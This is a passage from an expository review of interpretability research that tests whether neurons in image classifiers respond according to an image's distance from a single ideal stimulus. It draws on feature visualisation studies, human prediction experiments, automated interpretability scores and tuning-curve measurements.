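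For a single neuron, J has only one row, and the length of a small step is approximately |f(x + ε) − f(x)|. This is the trivial metric from before, applied to nearby images. At a smooth peak all the derivatives are zero, so every small step away from the ideal has length zero under JᵀJ.

Measuring distance across the whole layer avoids this circularity, but the distance claim then generally fails. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and neuron 1's ideal image produces activations of (10, 0), while two photographs produce (8, 0) and (8, 6). Neuron 1 responds equally to both photographs, yet their distances from the ideal in activation space are 2 and about 6.3. The distances differ because they depend on every neuron in the layer, not just neuron 1.

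Many differences between images can also have no effect on a layer's output. In the classifier of Nguyen and colleagues, a layer with 1,000 neurons would leave more than 150,000 independent directions in which a small change to the image has zero length when measured in that layer.

Matching human ratings does not determine which metric is correct. Feather and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which Berardino and colleagues fitted several models of vision to the same ratings of image quality. The models fitted equally well but disagreed about which small distortions should be most and least visible. People's ratings of how severe those distortions looked varied substantially.

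Feather and colleagues' method searches for the two distortions that best reveal such disagreements. They applied it to four models of early vision that Berardino and colleagues had fitted to human ratings. The relative effects of two random distortions were similar in all four models, but those of the two optimised distortions differed greatly from model to model. A neuron could therefore satisfy the distance claim under one metric that matches human ratings and violate it under another.

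### A separate metric for each neuron

A neuron whose response doesn't depend on colour will violate the distance claim under any metric that counts colour differences. One solution is to choose a set of image features in advance and weight them separately for each neuron, so that colour can have zero weight for this neuron and a large weight for another. This is a learned weighted distance like the one in hyper basis networks, but with different weights for every neuron.

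Klindt and colleagues found some evidence that the relevant kind of similarity varies across the visual system. In brain scans of people who looked at thousands of photographs, image similarity predicted the responses of combinations of voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) better than those of individual voxels. The improvement tended to be larger for colour similarity in lower visual areas and for category similarity in higher ones.

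Allowing each neuron its own measure of distance makes the claim easier to satisfy, so the claim then needs a stricter test. With 1,000 features, each neuron has 1,000 adjustable weights and 1,000 adjustable coordinates for its ideal stimulus, and a few hundred photographs cannot determine all 2,000 values. A close fit to those photographs is therefore weak evidence unless the same values also predict the neuron's responses to new images.

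Successful predictions of new responses support a distance model only if they are better than those of an ordinary weighted sum of the same features. The weighted sum contains no ideal point but might predict the responses just as well, so accurate predictions alone would not show that the neuron measures distance.

### Whether people can predict a neuron's response

Human judgement can also serve as the measure of similarity, without any formula. If a neuron's response depends on how much an image resembles an ideal, and people can see that resemblance, then showing them the ideal should help them predict the response.

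In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. They measured a channel's response as its activation averaged over all positions. For each channel, they took a photograph that activated it strongly and made two copies, each with a square patch covering part of the picture. They placed one patch to keep the activation as high as possible and the other to make it as low as possible.

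Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Most of them first saw nine reference images, which differed between groups. Each group had 50 crowd workers, and the two lead authors also completed every version.

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Lead authors |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Strongly activating photographs | 67% | 73% |
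| A mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The abstract gives 68% for feature visualisations, but the difference doesn't matter. Feature visualisations raised crowd workers' accuracy by seven or eight percentage points, and ordinary photographs helped about as much. Two rules that used no reference images each gave 63% accuracy: choosing the copy whose patch covered the less varied part of the photograph, and choosing the copy that left the main object more visible.

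Accuracy also tended to rise with the difference in activation between the two copies. In one of the two branches of the network that Zimmermann and colleagues sampled, the rank correlation was 0.49, but it was still 0.43 among participants who saw no reference images. Most of the relationship must therefore come from something other than people perceiving a graded similarity to the ideal. Perhaps the patches that reduced the activation most also covered the most conspicuous objects.

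The experiment tests only one kind of change, which is covering part of an image with a patch. The patches had a fixed size, so they could not always cover exactly the part of the image that affected the channel's activation. People may also have relied on aspects of the reference images that did not affect the activation. The results show that a picture of the ideal stimulus does little to help people predict the effect of a patch, but they do not rule out the distance claim under some other metric.

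*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used an easier task to compare nine image models. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. One new photograph was among those that activated the unit most in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and the other was among those that activated it least. The main dataset has 76,000 answers about 767 units.

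With photographs as references, people answered about 80% of the questions correctly, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. People were less accurate with feature visualisations in every model where these were tested. This is some evidence against the distance claim. Feature visualisations activate a unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the collection, so they should be better references if closeness to the strongest stimulus determined the response. People may find it harder to compare a photograph with an unfamiliar synthetic pattern, which may explain some of the gap.

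### The Machine Interpretability Score

Human experiments are too expensive to run on every unit of a network. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* automates the 2023 task by using DreamSim in place of the participants. Let E⁺ be nine strongly activating images and E⁻ nine weakly activating ones. For a new photograph q, the program calculates

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻),

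where s is the average similarity between q and the nine images in a set. If q⁺ is the new photograph that activates the unit strongly and q⁻ the one that activates it weakly, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]),

where σ is a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 1 and α adjusts the program's confidence. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such questions.

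Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.5 to the strongly activating images and 0.3 to the others, so its Δ is 0.2, while q⁻ has average similarities of 0.3 and 0.4, so its Δ is −0.1. The difference between the two Δs is 0.3. The paper gives α = 0.16 as a multiplier, but cosine similarities would then limit the score to about 0.65, and the reported scores reach 0.99. The software may instead divide by 0.16, which would give p = 0.87 in this example.

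With DreamSim, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy across the units from the 2023 experiment, close to the limit of 0.82 estimated from the noise in the human answers. The correlation was about 0.5 with LPIPS and 0.70 with DISTS, two other perceptual metrics. All three metrics gave nearly the same results for averages over whole models, so the choice of metric matters most for individual neurons, which the distance claim is about.

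The score also correctly predicted how well people would perform on new units. In this test, 236 people did the task with the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from GoogLeNet and another classifier, ResNet-50. They performed best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

The team then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour, so a score above chance does not require a learned ideal image.

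*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) used the score to study whether different networks develop the same neurons. It compared each neuron's score to the neuron's strongest correlation with any neuron in another network. In all 12 comparisons among four vision models, neurons with higher scores tended to have closer counterparts. The pattern was weaker in language models. In recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys, the correlations between the two measures were 0.158 and 0.135, neither statistically significant.

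Zhou and Klindt treat a high score as a sign that a neuron represents a single underlying variable. In their theory, such a neuron's activation is proportional to the amount of that variable, so it can keep rising without reaching an ideal value. Their theory is closer to Lettvin's account of frog nerve fibres than to the distance claim, even though the score comes from image similarity.

### Images with less extreme responses

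The Machine Interpretability Score depends only on the 200 photographs that activate a unit most and the 200 that activate it least. Shuffling the unit's responses to all the other photographs in ImageNet would not change the score. Three fur neurons could therefore score equally well even if one switches on whenever fur is present, another responds in proportion to the amount of fur, and the third responds to how close a photograph is to a single picture of fur.

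A person can also answer correctly when the right photograph doesn't resemble the strongly activating images. If the least activating photographs all show blue skies, a person can reject the new photograph with a blue sky and choose the other one. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* mentions this strategy and includes a version of the score with less extreme photographs, from the 2nd and 98th percentiles. That version still compares a high response with a low one.

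In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues tried something similar with people, using ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on images with captions. They kept the same reference images but took the new photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's responses, with correspondingly less extreme photographs at the low end. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit strongly, but in a collection of a million, 10,000 others activate it more.

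Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile. With feature visualisations as references, accuracy on less extreme photographs was close to chance. Units that were easy to interpret in the original task were not necessarily easy in the harder one. The harder task would be unfair if the most activating photographs formed a separate group, but the researchers concluded that this was unlikely because the units' responses had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. However, a unit with a smooth distribution of responses could still prefer several kinds of image, since each kind can produce the same range of activations.

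The drop in accuracy does not by itself refute the distance claim. Less extreme photographs differ less in activation, so they should differ less in their distance from the ideal, and people will make more mistakes. The claim could still be true if photographs at the 99th percentile are already so far from the ideal that people can barely see the resemblance. But a picture of the ideal would then be a poor guide to most of the unit's responses.

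Klindt and colleagues extended an automated version of the task to the middle of the response range. They used a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. For each pair of new images, their program chose the one most similar to any of the nine references, measuring similarity by average colour, LPIPS or category label. Accuracy fell under all three measures as the researchers narrowed the range of activations. In the hardest case, they used only images between the 45th and 55th percentiles.

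The rule of choosing the image nearest to any reference works as well for a neuron with nine different ideals as for a neuron with one. The label measure is also too coarse to show a gradual decline, because it gives two images a similarity of either 1 or 0. The narrower range applied to the references as well as the new images, so the hardest version no longer compared anything with the neuron's best stimulus. It tested whether images with slightly higher middling responses resemble one another. A neuron could fail that test even if its response fell steadily with distance from an ideal, because two images at the same distance can lie on opposite sides of the ideal and look nothing alike.

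## Whether a neuron has a single ideal image

The extreme value theorem guarantees that every neuron has an image that activates it most strongly, but that image may be extreme and unnatural, and very different images may activate the neuron almost as strongly.

In the best image for a first-layer neuron, every pixel with a nonzero weight is at its minimum or maximum value, so the image shows the sign of each weight but not its size. Suppose each pixel runs from −1 (black) through 0 (grey) to 1 (white), and the neuron's weights for three pixels are 0.9, 0.1 and −0.4. The weighted sum is highest when the pixels with positive weights are white and the pixel with the negative weight is black, which gives the image (1, 1, −1). The second pixel is as white as the first, although its weight is only a ninth as large.

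### How the search shapes the ideal

No simple rule gives the image that most activates a deep neuron, so researchers search for it by activation maximisation. Each round changes the image from x to x + η∇a(x), where η sets the step size and ∇a(x) lists the derivative of the activation with respect to each pixel. The program calculates these derivatives by working backwards through the layers. After each step, it adjusts the image to meet any limits the researchers have set.

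The search ends when no small change to the image raises the activation. The image is then a local maximum, and another image may activate the neuron more strongly.

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, searched for a neuron's optimal image only among images of one fixed length, as in Erhan's method. Their network learned from 10 million YouTube frames without labels, so it was not a classifier, but one of its neurons could tell faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". The optimised image for this neuron looked like a face, as did the 48 test images that activated it most. The neuron tolerated changes in a face's position, size and viewing angle, so images with very different pixels can produce similar responses.

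Limiting an image's length or pixel values is rarely enough to make it recognisable. According to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016), the set of possible images is so vast that many activate a neuron strongly without resembling anything. Researchers therefore use regularisers that penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, extreme pixel values, or small patches unlike those in real photographs, or that blur the image during the search.

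These choices can change which image counts as best. The table applies three of them to the three-pixel neuron. The penalty in the last row is half the total difference between neighbouring pixels.

| Restriction on the search | Best image | Neuron's response |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values between −1 and 1 | (1, 1, −1) | 1.40 |
| Length fixed at 1 | (0.91, 0.10, −0.40) | 0.99 |
| Pixel values between −1 and 1, with the penalty | (1, 1, 1) | 0.60 |

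The last search ends at a plain white image because the penalty lowers the score of (1, 1, −1) by 1, to 0.4, and leaves the score of plain white at 0.6. Anyone who saw only the white image would conclude that the neuron responds to overall brightness and would miss its negative weight.

Large networks are just as sensitive to these choices. An image search for an "ostrich" neuron strengthens any ostrich already in the picture, but it also adds pieces of new ones, so the result often contains many heads. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the repetition by updating the centre of the image more than its edges, which makes a single central object more likely. The single ostrich therefore reflects this restriction as well as what activates the neuron. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, searches in colour and in greyscale reached almost the same predicted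 response in the brain's face region, 0.343 and 0.339, but only the colour image had a layer of fine tinted texture over the face.

### Images that exceed every photograph

Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, measured how much more strongly a synthetic image can activate a neuron than photographs do. Their method, XDream, needs no derivatives, so it also works on brain cells. A generator network turns lists of numbers, or codes, into images. XDream starts with 20 codes, shows their images to the neuron and favours the codes whose images activate it most. It then mixes pairs of those codes, adds random changes and repeats the process. After 500 rounds, the neuron has received 10,000 images.

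One example was an output neuron of CaffeNet, a slightly modified version of the AlexNet classifier. Among the 1,431,167 photographs in the copy of ImageNet used, the highest activation was 40.55. XDream's image produced 72.42, 79% higher. XDream was also run on about 100 neurons in each of four layers of seven networks, and for the vast majority it found an image that activated the neuron more than any photograph did. For a neuron representing the class "loudspeaker", the best photograph showed a loudspeaker, while the optimised image had loudspeaker-like features but no realistic object.

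Even 72.42 may not be the maximum. When Xiao and Kreiman started the search from better photographs, neurons in later layers reached somewhat higher activations, so 10,000 images were probably too few to find the maximum. The results also depended on the generator. When XDream changed pixels directly instead of using a generator, it did poorly in most layers, though it matched the generators in an early one. The preferred image they report for a neuron is therefore the best that one generator and one search could produce.

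Such an image could still explain ordinary responses if photographs that lie closer to it always score higher. The activations alone don't show how close any photograph is. But if the ideal is very far from all photographs, the distance claim loses most of its content. Put the origin among the photographs and let u be the direction from there to the ideal x*. For a distant x*,

|x − x*| ≈ |x*| − u·x.

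The distance then depends almost entirely on u·x, which is a weighted sum. For example, suppose the ideal is at (100, 0) and three photographs are at (3, 0), (3, 4) and (2, 0). Their distances from the ideal are 97, 97.08 and 98. Moving four units sideways adds only 0.08 to the distance, while moving one unit directly away from the ideal adds 1. Any other distant point in the same direction would give almost the same ranking of the photographs, so the direction explains the responses and a picture of the ideal adds nothing to the explanation.

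### Whether networks process optimised images like photographs

An optimised image might also activate a neuron through a different path in the network than photographs do. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) first showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations show unrelated pictures while its responses to photographs barely change. They then looked for a similar mismatch in an unmodified network, Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet).

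They used the output neurons because each one represents a known class. At every layer, they measured how similarly the network responded to two images by the rank correlation between their activations. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the layers, a visualisation and the photographs of its class scored about 0, meaning that the activations for cat photographs were no more like those for the "cat" visualisation than like those for photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

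Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation could differ from photographs in its low-level details. They argue that it should still resemble them in the middle layers, where neurons respond to parts of objects. The result covers one network and one visualisation method, and is averaged over classes. It undermines the idea that the "cat" visualisation is an especially good example of a cat, if photographs of cats are as far from it as they are from photographs of pizzas. It doesn't refute the distance claim under a metric taken from the middle layers, because pizzas might be even further from the visualisation than cats are.

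In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues studied how much can be learned about a function from its maximum. Suppose a neuron's responses lie between 0 and 1, and a user who has its best and worst images and the responses to both must predict its response to a new image. A guess halfway between the lowest and highest responses is wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no prediction rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks, even if the user knows that the network has been trained. For any rule and any such neuron, there is another possible neuron that has the same best and worst images and the same responses to them, but for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. They also proved that no rule can reliably predict even whether the response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

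Two neurons can have the same best and worst images but respond differently to other images. For example, they might each compute a weighted sum of two pixels that range from 0 to 1, one with weights 0.9 and 0.1 and the other with weights 0.1 and 0.9. Both have their best image at (1, 1), with a response of 1, and their worst at (0, 0), with a response of 0. But for the image (1, 0), the first neuron's response is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. Among the kinds of function in the paper, the best and worst images are enough to predict responses exactly only when the function is constant or a straight line in a single input.

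The theorems concern guarantees over all possible images, including noise, so a rule that fails on some images might still do well on most photographs. They also don't rule out the distance claim, which is the kind of extra assumption such guarantees require. But the picture of x* alone cannot justify that assumption, because neurons that violate it can have the same best image.

### Matching typical activations instead of maximising one

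In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) gave up maximisation because optimised images looked unnatural. They instead adjust an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real photographs. For an output neuron, they use photographs chosen at random from its class, and for an inner neuron, the patches of photographs that activate it most.

The method sorts activations before comparing them. Suppose a channel's activations at four positions in a reference photograph are 0, 0, 1 and 5. If the generated image gives 4, 4, 4 and 4, the squared differences are 16, 16, 9 and 1, with an average of 10.5. If it gives 5, 0, 1 and 0, the difference after sorting is zero. Comparing sorted activations discourages repeated ostrich heads, which would produce high activations in too many positions, but allows the ostrich to be anywhere in the image. For inner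 neurons, the method also weights each activation by how much it contributes to the target neuron. Grass may appear in most of the photographs that activate a beak neuron without contributing to its response.

The table gives results for images of ImageNet classes generated using ResNet-50. The first column of figures shows how often ResNet-50 assigned an image to the intended class. The second shows how often CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, did so. Fourier and MACO are activation maximisation methods. DeepInversion looks for images that have a high class score and also match the statistics of natural activations.

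| Method | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.30% | 6.73% |
| MACO | 29.43% | 12.87% |
| DeepInversion | 100.00% | 29.90% |
| VITAL | 99.90% | 66.62% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.11% |

CLIP recognised VITAL's images almost as often as real photographs. The Fourier and MACO results are surprising because those methods raise the intended class's score, yet ResNet-50 usually chose a different class. Görgün and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant features in the images. They also mapped the next-to-last-layer activations for five dog breeds. The Fourier images for all five breeds fell on a single point away from all the real dog images, while VITAL's images fell in the middle of the real images of the correct breeds. Such maps distort distances, but five supposedly different ideals would be poor reference points if they were really that close together.

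In a study, 58 people also rated VITAL's images as better matches for a class name or a set of reference photographs than the other methods' images. When they described the images in their own words, they came closer to the correct class with VITAL's. VITAL also did well on a standard measure of realism, though Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is close to what their method optimises.

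These results show that images made to match typical activations are more recognisable than images made to maximise them. They don't show that neurons respond to distance from an ideal stimulus, because a typical image is not an ideal one. A neuron that responded this way would respond most strongly to its ideal image, so VITAL's image cannot be the ideal if any other image activates the neuron more strongly. Typical activations also depend on the choice of reference photographs. A random selection of bell peppers contains red and green ones, and their average activations may not be typical of either colour.

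### Several good images for one neuron

Repeating the search from different starting points tests whether a neuron has a single best image. Nguyen and colleagues report that Erhan and colleagues, in 2009, usually reached the same image from many random starts. Xiao and Kreiman ran XDream from ten random starts for each neuron and reached similar activations each time, with a standard deviation of less than 10%. The images differed in their pixels but had similar colours and shapes. In the TRIBE v2 study, five searches for the best image for the brain's face region produced facial features in five different arrangements.

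One end point may score slightly higher than the rest, so finding different end points does not strictly disprove that a neuron has a single best image. An exact tie between two unrelated images would be a coincidence in most networks. But a neuron can have a single best image and still violate the distance claim. Suppose a bell pepper neuron responds at 30 to its best image, a red pepper, and at 29.9 to a green one. A pixel-by-pixel average of the two is half as far from the red pepper as the green one is. If pixel distance determined the response, this blend would score between 29.9 and 30. A much lower score would mean the neuron has two separate peaks, which would fit Wang and Ponce's finding that units resemble radial basis functions only locally.

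Nguyen and colleagues looked for separate kinds of preferred image in a version of AlexNet. For each output neuron, they took the roughly 1,300 training photographs of its class and recorded the 4,096 activations each one produced in the next-to-last layer. They reduced these to a two-dimensional map and divided the map into ten clusters. They averaged the 15 photographs nearest each cluster's centre and started activation maximisation from that average instead of from noise.

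The ten searches for the bell pepper neuron produced red, yellow and green peppers, singly and in groups. The searches for the movie theatre neuron produced rows of seats and the outside of a building, by day and by night. Results for the grocery store neuron included shelves of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. Some of the grocery images looked so much like fruit that the network's top label for them was "custard apple" or "fig". Nguyen and colleagues also found several kinds of preferred image for neurons in hidden layers, with more kinds in later layers.

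The researchers chose the number of clusters, and starting from an average pepper of one colour makes the search likely to end at a pepper of that colour. If a neuron responded almost equally to every colour of pepper, the method would still return ten distinct pictures, even though the neuron's response would have one long ridge rather than separate peaks. A ridge would fit the distance claim no better than separate peaks, because images far apart along it would produce nearly the same response. In either case, one picture leaves out most of what activates the neuron.

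A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to several unrelated kinds of image, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, whereas red and green peppers belong to one category. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must help represent several.

A polysemantic neuron can have a unique best image that resembles none of the photographs that activate it. Let p be the amount of cat face in an image and q the amount of car front, each from 0 to 1, and suppose the neuron's response is p + q. The best image contains both features in full and produces a response of 2, while a photograph of a cat or a car produces 1. An image with half of each feature also produces 1, although its distance from the best image in p and q is 0.71 and each photograph's is 1. Distance from the best image therefore doesn't determine the neuron's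 response under this metric. Activation maximisation would return a hybrid of cat and car, which misrepresents a neuron that in practice responds to one or the other.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied whether neurons become more selective as models grow. They separated neurons that recur in independently trained models, which they call Rosetta Neurons, from the rest. To find these neurons, they ran the same 50,000 images through two models, correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other, and kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's closest match. They matched three families of image-recognition models (OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio) with image generators, at sizes from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, and none of their vision models was an ordinary classifier.

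The number of recurring neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would have only three to five times as many recurring ones, so they make up a smaller share of larger models. Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition among features for a limited number of neurons. In their account, each of the most useful features has a neuron mostly dedicated to it, so different models develop the same neurons for these features. A growing number of less useful features share the remaining neurons, in combinations that vary from model to model.

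To measure selectivity, the researchers showed GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, the 20 images that most activated each neuron, with maps of where the neuron responded, and asked whether a single visual feature explained all 20. At each model size, they tested five sets of 100 recurring neurons and five sets of 100 others. As model size increased, the share of neurons that GPT-5.4 judged to respond to one feature rose among the recurring neurons and fell among the others. This pattern held in OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the image generators. The number of recurring neurons also grew with model size, except in DINOv3, a newer model family, where the two had no clear relationship.

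GPT-5.4's judgments are imperfect. In a separate test, it saw a neuron's top 20 images and then had to pick out the five strongly activating images from a set of ten. It classified 79.2% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. When it saw more images, it judged fewer neurons to respond to a single feature, though the gap between the two groups stayed about the same. Dravid and colleagues note that the verdict also depends on the level of description, since a neuron that responds to cats and dogs responds to one feature if "mammal" counts as a feature, but to two if each species counts separately.

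A favourable verdict is also much weaker than the claim that a neuron has one ideal image. The instructions to GPT-5.4 counted "striped patterns" as a single feature, and a neuron that responds to stripes can respond equally to a zebra and a deckchair. An unfavourable verdict counts against a single ideal, because the neuron's strongest responses come from images with no evident feature in common. If the trend holds in classifiers, the neurons that a single image describes worst would make up a greater share in larger networks.

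## How the response changes as an image moves away from the peak

If a neuron responds to distance from an ideal stimulus, its response must fall equally fast in every direction from that stimulus. Researchers can test this for one kind of change at a time with a tuning curve, which they measure by varying a single property of an image, such as its orientation, and recording the neuron's response at each value.

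### Tuning curves in classifiers

Ten neurons in a middle layer of GoogLeNet, called curve detectors, each respond to arcs at a particular orientation. As an arc rotates away from a neuron's preferred orientation in either direction, the response falls, giving a roughly Gaussian tuning curve. As one neuron's response fades, another's rises, so together the ten neurons cover all orientations. Simple drawings of arcs can activate them up to 24 standard deviations above their average response to photographs. The strongest responses come from arcs that match the neuron's optimised image in both orientation and curvature.

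Other properties of the arc matter much less. The neurons respond to arcs with a wide range of radii, and even a straight edge, which is an arc of infinite radius, activates them a little. Colour and brightness have hardly any effect. A distance metric with separate weights for each neuron could account for this, but sudden jumps in the response are harder to account for. A barely visible change in orientation or curvature can shift the response by several standard deviations, so the smooth bump describes only the general trend. Curve detectors in two earlier layers also have a second, lower peak, because they respond weakly to arcs that face the opposite way.

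Units in layers nearer the output often have several peaks. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (Tripp, 2016) compared AlexNet and another classifier, VGG-16, with published recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects. Tripp rotated three-dimensional models of a bent wire, a scooter and a human head, and recorded the responses of units in each network's last three layers. Most IT neurons responded best to one view of a wire-like object, and their responses fell off along a roughly Gaussian curve as the object rotated away from that view. Most of the network units had several peaks. Some units in AlexNet's third-last layer had narrow, roughly Gaussian peaks like those in IT, but each unit had two, perhaps because AlexNet's training set included mirror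 images of the photographs.

A neuron can satisfy the distance claim and still have several response peaks as an object rotates. Rotation moves the image along a curved path that eventually returns to its starting point, and such a path can approach the ideal more than once. For example, if a neuron's ideal is a vertical bar, a bar that makes a full turn is vertical twice, so the tuning curve has two peaks. A straight path through image space is a better test. Along it, the ordinary distance to a fixed point shrinks to one minimum and then grows, so a neuron that satisfies the claim can have only one peak.

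Tripp found closer agreement with inferotemporal cortex (IT) for position and size. As an object moved sideways across the picture, many units' responses rose and fell along a roughly Gaussian curve. As the object's size changed, a unit's response in AlexNet most often stayed above half its peak over a range of about one octave (a doubling of size), compared with about 1.5 octaves in IT.

Size tuning can also show whether a single peak explains a unit's responses to several shapes. If shape and size contribute separately to an image's distance from the ideal, changing the shape adds the same amount at every size, so the unit should prefer the same size for all shapes. Only a small fraction of units in any layer did so. Preferred positions were more consistent, and a substantial fraction of units preferred the same position for all the shapes or all but one.

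A picture can change greatly in appearance without reducing a unit's response. Tripp tested 12 pairs of pictures from an earlier study of IT, each a complex picture and a simplified version of it, such as a striped cat reduced to one striped ball on top of another. In many cases, a substantial fraction of the AlexNet units that responded most strongly to the complex picture responded at least as strongly to the simplified one. However, the complex picture was only the best of 68 images, so it was probably not the ideal stimulus.

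Whether a tuning curve counts as a peak or a slope can depend on how researchers classify it. In *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs Through Weight Similarity*, Truong and Hasson (2025) showed small networks 13 rings of increasing radius and recorded a layer of 121 units. Most of the networks had an extra training objective that made neighbouring units alike, and the rest were ordinary networks included for comparison. For each unit, the researchers first fitted a straight line to the 13 responses and labelled it increasing or decreasing if the correlation was stronger than 0.8. They fitted a Gaussian only to the remaining units, and counted a unit as peaked if the Gaussian explained more than half of the variation in its responses. Peaked units were rare in networks trained on handwritten digits and much more common in networks trained on the small photographs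 of CIFAR-10.

This order of tests favours slopes, because a bell curve resembles a slope when most of the tested range lies on one side of its peak. For example, a Gaussian that peaks at the tenth ring and has a standard deviation of five rings correlates at 0.90 with the ring number. Truong and Hasson's procedure would label it as increasing, although it falls after the tenth ring. Their counts of peaked units may therefore be too low.

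### Images that produce the same response

A tuning curve shows how the response varies with one kind of change, but an image can change in thousands of ways. In their 2022 study of level sets, Wang and Ponce chose a response and searched among the images that produce it for those nearest to and farthest from a peak. If the distance claim holds, the nearest and farthest images are equally far from the peak.

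They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a classifier whose training included images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. This kind of training makes a network less sensitive to changes that people can hardly see. All the test images came from DeePSim, a generator whose codes contain 4,096 numbers. For each unit, an initial search found an image I* that activated the unit as strongly as possible. Further searches then looked for the code z that minimised

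|f(G(z)) − c| + β D(G(z), I*),

where G(z) is the generated image, f the unit's response, c the target response and D the LPIPS distance. The first term keeps the response close to the target. With β = 5, the second term pulls the image towards I*, and with β = −5 it pushes the image away.

Local searches started at I* and minimised, maximised or ignored the distance. Global searches started from a random code and either maximised or ignored it. Wang and Ponce ran each of the five kinds of search 40 times for every combination of 11 target responses and 60 units in each of six layers, a total of 792,000 searches.

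In the next-to-last layer, the longest distance that the local searches found for a unit was on average 1.77 times the shortest, with a standard deviation of 0.46 across units. This ratio was larger in the middle layers, where some changes to the image barely reduced the response and others reduced it quickly.

The ratio measures how much the sharpness of the peak varies with direction. Near a smooth peak, the response falls by approximately ks²/2 when the image moves a distance s, where k is the sharpness in that direction. To make the response fall by an amount Δ, the image has to move a distance of

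s = √(2Δ/k).

If k is 4 in the sharpest direction and 1 in the flattest, the image must move twice as far in the flattest direction for the same drop in response. A distance ratio of 1.77 corresponds to values of k that differ by a factor of about 3.1.

If a unit's response depended only on distance from the peak, the ratio would be exactly 1. Wang and Ponce call the measured ratio of 1.77 surprisingly close to this, which is reasonable given how many directions there are and how flat the response could have been along some of them. They conclude that units in the highest layers behave approximately like radial basis functions near a peak. The approximation is rough, since two images can produce the same response when one is 77% farther from the peak than the other. Search errors could also make the ratio too small, if a search stops before reaching the longest distance, or too large, if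 it reaches a more extreme distance by missing its target response.

At the same response level, the global searches found images farther from I* than the local searches did. The average distance was 1.53 and 1.62 times as large at two points in the middle of the network, and the ratio was greater in higher layers. Wang and Ponce infer that units generally have several separate peaks. They describe the peaks of middle-layer units as linked by something like mountain ridges, and those of high-layer units as more isolated.

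For this inference, Wang and Ponce assume that a search starting anywhere in a connected level set can reach every other part of it. In practice, a search in thousands of dimensions can get stuck, which would make a single long, winding ridge look like several separate peaks.

The evidence against a single peak does not depend on whether I* is the unit's best image. Some images that produce the same response lie much farther from I* than others. If I* is the best image, distance from it does not determine the response. If a better image exists elsewhere, I* is a second peak, which the distance claim does not allow. When distance is measured with LPIPS, the claim fails in both cases, unless the initial search stopped before it reached a peak.

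This is why Wang and Ponce compare high-layer units to radial basis functions only locally. Suppose two images each produce half of a unit's maximum response, the first because it is moderately far from I* and the second because it is moderately far from a different peak. A curve fitted around I* would predict the response to the first image fairly well, but it would predict almost no response to the second, which may look nothing like I*.

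The experiment used an adversarially trained network and images generated by DeePSim, both of which made equal fall-off more likely. An ordinary classifier can react strongly to invisible changes, so the nearest image with a given response might be almost identical to I* and the ratio very large. Adversarial training reduces this sensitivity, and DeePSim may be unable to produce the fine patterns that exploit it. The sudden jumps in GoogLeNet's curve detectors suggest that an ordinary classifier would do worse on this test. Wang and Ponce chose their network because it ranked highly on Brain-Score, a leaderboard that compares networks with visual cortex, so their result may be a better guide to cortex than to most classifiers.

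### What a bell shape proves

Wang and Ponce have also mapped responses around a peak in two directions at once, in the same classifier and in macaque monkeys. They varied the generator's codes but kept their length fixed, because changing the length mostly changes the contrast. The resulting images form a grid on a hemisphere with the optimised image at its centre. *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) treats traditional tuning curves as slices through such a map of responses, and reports smooth, bell-shaped tuning around the peaks.

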